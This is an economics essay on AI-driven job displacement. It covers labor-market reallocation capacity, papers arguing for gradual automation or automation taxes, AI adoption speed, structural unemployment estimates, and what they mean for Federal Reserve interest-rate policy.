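Each person who joins the queue slows down everyone else in it. When the queue is 5% of the workforce, each worker gets through at a rate of 0.48 a year. But adding one more worker raises the total number who get through by only 0.11 a year, so about three-quarters of the newcomer's chance of getting through is offset by lower chances for the others.

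At the peak of the slow path, displacing one more worker causes a total loss equal to 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker loses 1.22 years, and the other 1.29 falls on people who wait longer for a job or give up. For a worker displaced five years later, the loss to others is 0.46 years, partly because the queue for jobs is shorter and partly because the model discounts later losses.

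The firm that automates the job doesn't pay for the delay it causes, so it will automate at the peak even when waiting five years would reduce its profits only slightly. Society would be better off if the firm waited, unless its gain from automating early exceeded 1.29 years of average earnings per displaced worker.

### How many people the economy can move

These results depend on the economy's capacity to move workers between occupations, which Levy Yeyati assumes because no one has measured it. The formula for how queues form is also an assumption, though a different formula hardly changes the break-even gain. In the 2024 program year, 37,119 displaced workers received training under the main US program, about 0.02% of the labor force. But most people who change occupation never take a government course, so this figure is a poor guide to capacity.

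Ordinary labor market flows give a better idea of the size of this capacity. If 4% of the labor force is unemployed and a quarter of them find jobs each month, about 12% of the labor force moves from unemployment into work each year. At the US average, 44% of them change broad occupation, which is 5.3% of the labor force and twice the capacity in the model's main scenario. However, most of these moves cancel out. Net mobility is 4.3% of unemployment spells, or about 0.5% of the labor force a year, a fifth of the capacity in that scenario.

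The net figure is a lower bound because it counts the moves that shrinking and growing occupations needed in the past, not the most that were possible. The real limit could lie anywhere between the two figures. In the model, the welfare break-even gain is 3.4% at the top of this range, peaks at 9.0% in between, and is 7.6% near the bottom. The break-even gain falls again at very low capacity because so many workers leave the labor force even under slow adoption that faster adoption does less additional harm.

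Capacity can also grow. If it expanded by 5% a year, the break-even gain in the main scenario would fall from 7.2% to 6.5%. The improvement is small because the fast path ends before much of the new capacity exists.

### Other arguments for a gradual transition

Firms may automate too fast even if there is no queue. In *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), this happens because displaced workers can't borrow. They get occasional chances to move to another occupation, and some spend about four months out of work when they do. They also permanently lose 18% of their productivity. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate and ignore that displaced workers need money most in the first years, when their income is lowest.

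Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best response is a temporary tax on investment in automation. It starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over ten years and falls close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automating half of the work that will eventually be automated takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. Giving displaced workers the same benefit in cash would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total.

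Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the decline of routine jobs since 1980, which was slow. Half of the remaining automation happens within 8 years on Levy Yeyati's slow path and within 2.4 years on the fast path. Beraja and Zorzi report that slowing automation brings larger gains when displaced workers' pay falls behind faster than it did in their data, so the case for a tax on AI could be stronger.

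*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2023) argues for gradual automation on grounds of fairness. Its model uses Lucas and Prescott's islands, and workers in disrupted jobs stay in those jobs at lower pay until they can leave. Only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs leave each year, so half would still be there after about 26 years. The optimal tax on automation is 10% to 12.5% in the first decade and falls after that. It reduces disrupted workers' welfare loss from 6–8% to less than 2%.

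Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower improvement in automation technology. A small tax on automation mostly deters uses that barely save money, and it raises revenue that the government can hand out, whereas slower progress would make even the most valuable uses more expensive. A tax on replacing workers and a limit on AI development could therefore slow displacement by the same amount but have quite different costs.

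The other obstacle to reallocation is a lack of the right skills. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in which new technology raised demand for certain occupations. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines created factory work that resembled many existing jobs, and older and younger workers moved into it to a similar extent. After 1980, computers and communications technology favored occupations that needed very different skills. Pay in those occupations rose quickly, but their share of employment hardly grew for twenty years. It then grew only because young people entered them, while older workers stayed in their existing occupations.

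| | How displaced or older workers move | What holds them back | Pay in the occupations that take workers in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati | Retrain, or leave the labor force | Limited capacity | Falls as newcomers arrive |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Get occasional chances to switch | No borrowing, lost skills | Rises |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Leave slowly, working for less until then | Time to find or qualify for other jobs | Rises |
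| Adão and colleagues | Barely move | Skills too different | Rises, then eases as young workers enter |

The models differ most in the last column. In the second and third models, automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, so displaced workers have something better to move to. Levy Yeyati's model counts AI's productivity gain separately, and the gain doesn't raise wages in the sector that takes displaced workers. If cheaper AI services raised demand for plumbers and nurses, fewer people would give up than the model predicts.

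Levy Yeyati also leaves out aging, which would prevent a larger share of layoffs on the slow path than on the fast one. At the peak of the slow path, 7.5% of the jobs due for automation disappear each year, compared with 25% at the peak of the fast path. About 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an employer who didn't replace them could avoid a third of the layoffs at the slow peak but only a tenth at the fast one. Young people would then have fewer openings, as already seems to be happening in exposed occupations.

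### Does displacement wait for downturns?

Even a slow transition could bring sudden job losses if firms wait for a recession to make the cuts. They have reason to wait because reorganizing an office costs less when there is little work to interrupt, and a firm that has to lay people off anyway may choose those whose work software can do.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued that essentially all US losses of routine jobs, such as factory and clerical work, since the 1980s have come during downturns, and that the jobs did not return afterwards. They concluded that this explains why total employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09, even though output was growing again.

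Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the argument on other rich countries, which also lost routine jobs to technology. Their 2017 paper, *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries that relied heavily on routine work or robots. Jobless recoveries in the United States may therefore be due to something particular to that country, either alone or in combination with technology.

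Timing alone is also weak evidence, for much the same reason Abraham and Katz gave against Lilien. Many routine manual jobs are in factories and on building sites, which lose work in every recession with or without automation. These jobs did not come back, which suggests a lasting change, but imports could be part of the reason.

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers find that moves by unemployed workers change the size of occupations mostly when unemployment is high. In manual occupations, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the change from these moves happened in such periods. This is partly automatic, because more unemployed people are available to move then. In their model, these moves also account for only 3.9 of the 10.1 points that routine manual work lost, so moves during high unemployment account for 2.6 to 2.9 points, a little over a quarter of the decline.

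If AI displacement happened only in recessions, even the slow path would strain the labor market. Suppose 28% of the workforce lost their jobs over 14.6 years, all during two 18-month recessions. Displacement during those three years would average 9.3% of the workforce a year, more than the peak of the fast path. It would also come when employers had the fewest openings. So far, AI-exposed work has started shrinking without a recession, because employers have cut hiring rather than laying people off. Layoffs may still be more likely in a recession.

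### Which path adoption is closer to

The Census Bureau's business survey gives a rough estimate of κ. On the S-curve, ln(a/(1 − a)) rises by κ each year. The share of firms that use AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied, and that implies

κ = [ln(0.246/0.754) − ln(0.173/0.827)] / 0.88 years ≈ 0.5

At that speed, adoption takes nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90%, which is between the times for the two paths. The rise from 3.7% to about 10% under the survey's earlier, narrower question also implies a κ of about 0.5.

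Other measures give different speeds. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's charts show use rising from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, which implies a transition of six or seven years. In a survey series that Poleg tracks, the share of employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week rose from about 30% in late 2024 to nearly 40% in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the transition would take around 17 years.

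All these estimates assume that everyone eventually uses AI. If only half of firms ever did, the Census figures would imply a faster transition, lasting six or seven years. The level of adoption is also uncertain. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, twice the Census figure for AI use.

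*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, though in most of these occupations and tasks the share is still below half. Exposure scores explain only about half of the differences in use between workers, because some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work.

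Displacement is much further behind. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over three years, or about 0.2% a year. Even on Levy Yeyati's slow path, displacement is already 0.9% a year when adoption is at 10%.

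Firms are fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. Bonney and colleagues report that in the same winter, firms expected 22% of firms to be using it within six months, and just under 22% were using it in July. Predicting job cuts three years ahead is harder, especially as AI has improved a lot since the executives answered.

Job losses from AI can follow a different curve from AI adoption, because firms may spend years using AI to help their staff before they reorganize work around it. These losses would then start later than one would predict from adoption figures but could rise faster, particularly if a recession pushed many firms to reorganize at once.

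## How displacement in exposed occupations reaches total unemployment

The direct effect of AI displacement on unemployment is the number of people displaced each month multiplied by the average number of months they take to find work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9% of US workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 0.075% of the workforce a month. Unemployment would be 0.3 percentage points higher if each person took four months to find a new job, and 0.9 points higher if each took a year.

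The total effect could be larger if displaced workers make it harder for other people to find or keep jobs, or smaller if AI creates jobs elsewhere.

### Crowding into other occupations

A clerk who gives up on office work and applies to shops competes with everyone else who wants a shop job. If shops don't hire more people, each job a clerk gets is one that somebody else misses. Shops may hire more people if pay falls, so this crowding can lower pay, raise unemployment or both. In Levy Yeyati's model, it lowers pay but doesn't raise unemployment.

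The size of the effect depends on how many people move. By Ahn and Carollo's count, the most exposed occupations hold 4% of the labor force and the least exposed hold 34%. If a quarter of the most exposed workers moved into the least exposed occupations, the number of workers there would rise by 3%. If each 1% increase in workers lowered pay by half a percent, pay there would fall by 1.5%. But if a quarter of the workers in all occupations with at least half their tasks exposed moved, the number of workers in the least exposed occupations would rise by 17%, and pay there would fall by about 8%.

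There is little sign yet that displaced workers are crowding into less exposed work. Crowding would lower the number of vacancies per jobseeker there, and that number is roughly back at its pre-pandemic level.

### Few unexposed jobs for office workers

About 77% of the labor force works in occupations where AI could help with fewer than half the tasks, so such jobs are plentiful. But the jobs most similar to office work are also exposed. The table shows Ahn and Carollo's exposure scores for some jobs a bookkeeping clerk could move to. The clerk's own occupation scores 80%.

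| Kind of work | Share of tasks exposed |
|---|---|
| Similar office work | Insurance claims clerk 83%, billing clerk 77%, secretary 66%, receptionist 53% |
| Work that needs a license | Registered nurse 38%, schoolteacher 33% |
| Work that needs little formal training | Retail salesperson 34%, waiter 18%, janitor 0% |

Many displaced workers take similar jobs, and Lichtenberg reports that the jobs they find tend to be exposed to AI as well. Some may therefore lose their work to AI more than once. If a third of the 9% of workers displaced in Goldman's forecast were displaced a second time, AI would cause about 12 job losses per 100 workers instead of 9, and the rise in unemployment would be a third larger.

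Highly exposed workers in industries that use a lot of AI live mostly in large metropolitan areas. Many could end up looking for the same jobs in the same city, although large cities offer more kinds of work.

### Lost spending

People who lose their income spend less, which can put other people out of work. Veronica Guerrieri, Guido Lorenzoni, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning studied this for pandemic shutdowns in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (2022). When restaurants close, people who still have an income can buy other things or save the money for later. If they are more willing to postpone spending than to switch to other goods, sales fall even at businesses that stay open, and the loss of supply causes a shortage of demand. This happens more easily if the restaurant workers can't borrow, because they then have to cut their spending sharply.

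Unlike a shutdown, automation leaves the product for sale, often at a lower price, so customers have no reason to postpone buying it. The effect on total demand depends on whether the people who gain from automation increase their spending by as much as the displaced workers cut theirs.

Suppose software that costs $10,000 a year replaces a clerk who earned $50,000, and the clerk cuts her spending by $25,000. The software supplier spends its $10,000 on staff and equipment. If the clerk's former employer keeps the $40,000 it saves and its owners spend a tenth of that, total spending falls by $11,000. If competition instead forces the employer to pass on the $40,000 in lower prices, and customers spend three-quarters of it on other things, total spending rises by $15,000.

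Lost spending is probably tiny so far. A fifth of the rise in unemployment, roughly 230,000 people, is specific to workers with high exposure and high adoption. If each of them has cut spending by $25,000 a year, the total is about $6 billion, or less than 0.02% of US output. The loss could be larger if people who still have jobs are saving more because they fear losing them.

### New demand and data centers

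AI can also raise demand for the workers it helps, if lower costs increase sales enough. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that jobs created this way have offset only part of the losses, and that the net effect of AI over the previous year was to reduce job growth by about 16,000 a month and raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

The most visible job gain is in building data centers. Goldman economists estimate that construction jobs tied to data centers have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, up from the 212,000 estimated in Goldman's June report (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). From May 2023 to October 2026, companies announced 208,000 layoffs they attributed to AI.

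These two numbers don't mean that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. The layoff count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. It averages about 5,000 a month, less than half of Goldman's June estimate of a net 11,000 jobs a month lost to AI in affected industries. The construction figure is an estimate of jobs above trend, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

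Few displaced office workers are likely to get these jobs, since a bookkeeper can't quickly become an electrician. But the boom supports spending throughout the economy. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of output, which is far more than the spending that displaced workers have cut. Some of that money goes to foreign manufacturers, which reduces the number of US jobs it supports. The 319,000 construction workers who could lose their jobs if the boom ended make up about 0.2% of the labor force.

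### Jobseekers in the wrong place

In 1987 the economists Richard Jackman and Stephen Roper proposed a way to measure unemployment that comes from a mismatch between jobseekers and vacancies. Their condition for having no such unemployment is that every sector has the same share of the jobseekers as it has of the vacancies. Nobody could then improve their chances by moving. If the shares differ, structural unemployment is the number of people who would have to move to make them equal:

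SU = ½ × Σ |Uᵢ − (U/V) × Vᵢ|

Here Uᵢ and Vᵢ are the jobseekers and vacancies in sector i, and U and V are the totals. The sum is halved because each move narrows the gap in two sectors. In the earlier example, two occupations had 100 jobseekers each, with 90 vacancies in one and 10 in the other. For jobseekers to be distributed in the same proportions as vacancies, 80 of the 200 would have to move, leaving 180 in the first occupation and 20 in the second.

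Ahn and Carollo extended this from sectors to individuals. Nobody can count the vacancies open to one person, so they used each person's estimated chance of finding a job instead. In the standard model of hiring, that chance is

f = A × θ^α

where θ is market tightness, A is how efficiently the market matches people with jobs, and α is how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. Differences in people's chances can therefore stand in for differences in tightness. If the chances follow a bell curve, the formula becomes approximately

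SU ≈ U × SD / (α × f × √(2π))

where U is now the unemployment rate and SD is the standard deviation of people's chances. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models widened this spread by 0.8 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. With unemployment at 4%, an average job-finding rate of 30% and α at 0.3, structural unemployment rises by

4 × 0.008 / (0.3 × 0.3 × 2.51) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

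If α is 0.5, the rise is 0.09 points, because the same gap in people's chances then implies a smaller gap in vacancies.

This may be too high for two reasons. First, the formula counts people who are looking in the wrong occupation, but many of them would still be unemployed for a while if they switched. In the example, 40% of jobseekers are in the wrong occupation, yet the uneven vacancies raise unemployment by only about a tenth. Second, the 0.8-point widening comes from Ahn and Carollo's fixed-weight estimates, which partly reflect the spread of AI rather than a change in hiring.

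A more basic problem is that the formula uses the same A for everyone. In Ahn and Carollo's data, highly exposed workers have more vacancies per jobseeker than other workers but find jobs more slowly. Their advantage in vacancies has shrunk since 2023. Applying Jackman and Roper's original formula to vacancies in exposed and unexposed work would probably show that the mismatch between the two has fallen.

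### The natural rate

Ahn and Carollo also estimated the natural rate of unemployment in a way that doesn't depend on mismatch. For each of their four groups of workers, they separated the slow trends in job loss and job finding from the business cycle. They then put the trends into the steady-state formula, s/(s + f), and averaged the groups.

By this method, the natural rate has risen by about 0.2 points since the end of 2022. Workers with high exposure and high adoption account for 0.12 points of the rise, those with high exposure but low adoption for 0.05, and those with low exposure and low adoption for another 0.05. Ahn and Carollo suggest that immigration or supply shocks caused this last part, but displaced office workers crowding into low-exposure jobs would look the same in their data.

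The margin of error is wide, and Ahn and Carollo describe the result as an upside risk to the natural rate rather than a firm estimate. The result also depends on their assumption that a business cycle lasts three years. Hiring has been slow for longer than that, so the method may count part of an ordinary slowdown as a lasting change. Even if AI caused all of the 0.2 points, that would explain less than a third of the 0.7-point rise in unemployment over the same period.

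### A model in which AI learns from workers

Much larger effects are possible in theory. In Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work, and errors wear its abilities down. Its capability grows at the rate

μH − δ

where H is the share of the workforce with a job, μ is how fast AI learns from workers and δ is how fast errors erode what it has learned. Better AI makes workers more productive but also gives firms more chances to replace them. The economy can end up in three places:

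- Errors outpace learning, so AI fades away and employment returns to normal.
- AI keeps improving, and productivity grows so fast that a worker with AI is worth more to the firm than AI alone. Firms replace nobody, and employment rises slightly.
- Firms replace workers whenever they can. AI then has fewer people to learn from, and it stops improving when learning only just makes up for errors.

Wang and Wong's estimates produce the third outcome. Employment falls by 23%, from 95% of the workforce to 73%, and about half of the loss occurs in the first five years. Output per worker rises by 366%.

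AI stops improving when μH, the learning rate times employment, equals the error rate δ, so long-run employment is δ/μ. Once the economy is heading for this outcome, the size of the loss depends only on these two rates, not on how many tasks AI can do, what it costs or how easily people find other jobs. The evidence for both rates is weak, because neither is a measurement of how much AI learns from the people who use it. For the learning rate, Wang and Wong used 0.001, a common step size for training neural networks, and assumed that AI takes one such step in every hour that someone works with it. For the error rate, they assumed that AI loses half its ability every 18 months, by analogy with Moore's law, which describes how fast computer chips improve.

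They also assumed that 30% of workers use AI, the midpoint of survey estimates, which range from 20% to 40%. The table shows the results of their formula across that range.

| Workers who use AI | Learning rate (μ) | Long-run employment | Employment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 95% | None, because AI fades away |
| 30% | 0.63 | 73% | 23% |
| 40% | 0.84 | 55% | 42% |

The model also doesn't fit what has happened so far. In the 23% case, unemployed people find jobs faster than before, because AI makes workers more productive and firms post more vacancies. All the extra unemployment comes from firms replacing workers. In the United States since 2022, exposed workers have instead found jobs more slowly, and few have been laid off. In the model, employment also falls by about 11% within five years, yet unemployment is low four years after ChatGPT's release.

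Wang and Wong find that subsidizing jobs at risk from AI would make society better off, because a firm that replaces a worker ignores what AI could have learned from that person. This conclusion also depends on AI learning from workers.

### A simulation in which AI applies for jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. Each firm starts with eight positions. People take time to find openings, while every AI system without a job applies to five firms in each period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the work. They dismiss a person if replacing them with an AI system would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

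The results depend most on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1%.

| Cost of AI relative to a person's wage | Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5 | 7.2 points | 22 |
| 70% | 2 | 4.1 points | 22 |
| 70% | 4 | 0.7 points | 14 |
| 70% | 8 | 0.3 points | 9 |
| 100% | 2 | 9.2 points | 0 |

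When demand is very elastic, firms that cut costs by using AI grow so much that they still need almost as many people as before. AI does about a third of the work in every row, so the elasticity mainly affects whether people keep jobs alongside it.

AI that costs as much as a person displaces more people than cheap AI. Firms expand to 312 positions when AI is cheap, compared with 277 when it costs the same as a person. At equal cost, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, but AI applicants fill many of the openings before people find them. Unemployment rises by 8.5 points even if each AI system applies to only one firm per period.

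This resembles the US pattern of slower hiring without many layoffs, but the size of the effect comes from the model's assumptions. The supply of AI applicants never runs out. Wages are fixed, so people can't compete with AI by accepting lower pay, and wages can't fall to encourage hiring. More than a quarter of the people are jobless even without AI, which makes the simulated job market far weaker than the American one. Fofanah notes that the results show a mechanism and are not estimates for real markets.

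### Unemployment at 4.0%

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October, which leaves little room for a large effect of AI on the total so far. But the rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people that month, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Over the year, the labor force shrank by 1 million. If those million people were all looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6%. That is an upper limit, since many people retire or leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

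Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics argues that the economy is close to full employment and that employers can't find enough people. If that were the main reason, pay would probably be rising quickly, but wages grew 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests instead that employers may be holding back because of high interest rates and inflation.

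### Why the cause matters for interest rates

The Federal Reserve can reduce cyclical unemployment, which comes from weak spending, by cutting interest rates. When unemployment is structural, the extra spending does little for people whose skills don't fit the vacancies and mostly raises pay and prices.

Fed governor Lisa Cook applied this reasoning to AI in February 2026, when unemployment was 4.3% (*Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*). If AI raises productivity, unemployment could rise while the economy grows strongly, and the rise might not reflect spare capacity. Cook warned that rate cuts might then be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation, and said that education and workforce programs may be better suited to the problem.

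Suppose unemployment is 4.5% and the Fed believes the natural rate is 4.2%. It would conclude that lower interest rates could remove 0.3 points of unemployment. If AI has raised the natural rate to 4.4%, only 0.1 points can be removed this way, and a rate cut meant to remove all 0.3 would push inflation up. Even a change as small as Ahn and Carollo's 0.2 points therefore matters, but the margin of error makes it hard for the Fed to act on.

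Cook's argument fits some of the ways AI could raise unemployment better than others. Lower interest rates would do little for a bookkeeper whose only options are other exposed jobs, but they would help if waiters were losing their jobs because displaced workers were spending less. With inflation at 3.7%, weak spending doesn't look like the main problem now. Lower rates might still help many of the unemployed, since Borovičková and Macaluso attribute at most a third of the slowdown in people leaving unemployment to exposed workers with stable careers.

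AI also affects the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up inflation nor holds back employment. Cook thinks investment in data centers and chips may have raised it, in which case a given interest rate restrains the economy less than it used to. The neutral rate could fall later if the gains from AI go mostly to well-off people, who spend a smaller share of their income.

Cyclical unemployment can also become structural if firms use a downturn to automate, because cutting rates afterward would not bring those jobs back. Goldman's Joseph Briggs studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted and found that their employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. If the Fed kept rates high to fight inflation and unemployment rose by two points, similar occupations might lose an extra 8% of their jobs. Part of that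 link may exist because these occupations always lose more jobs in recessions.
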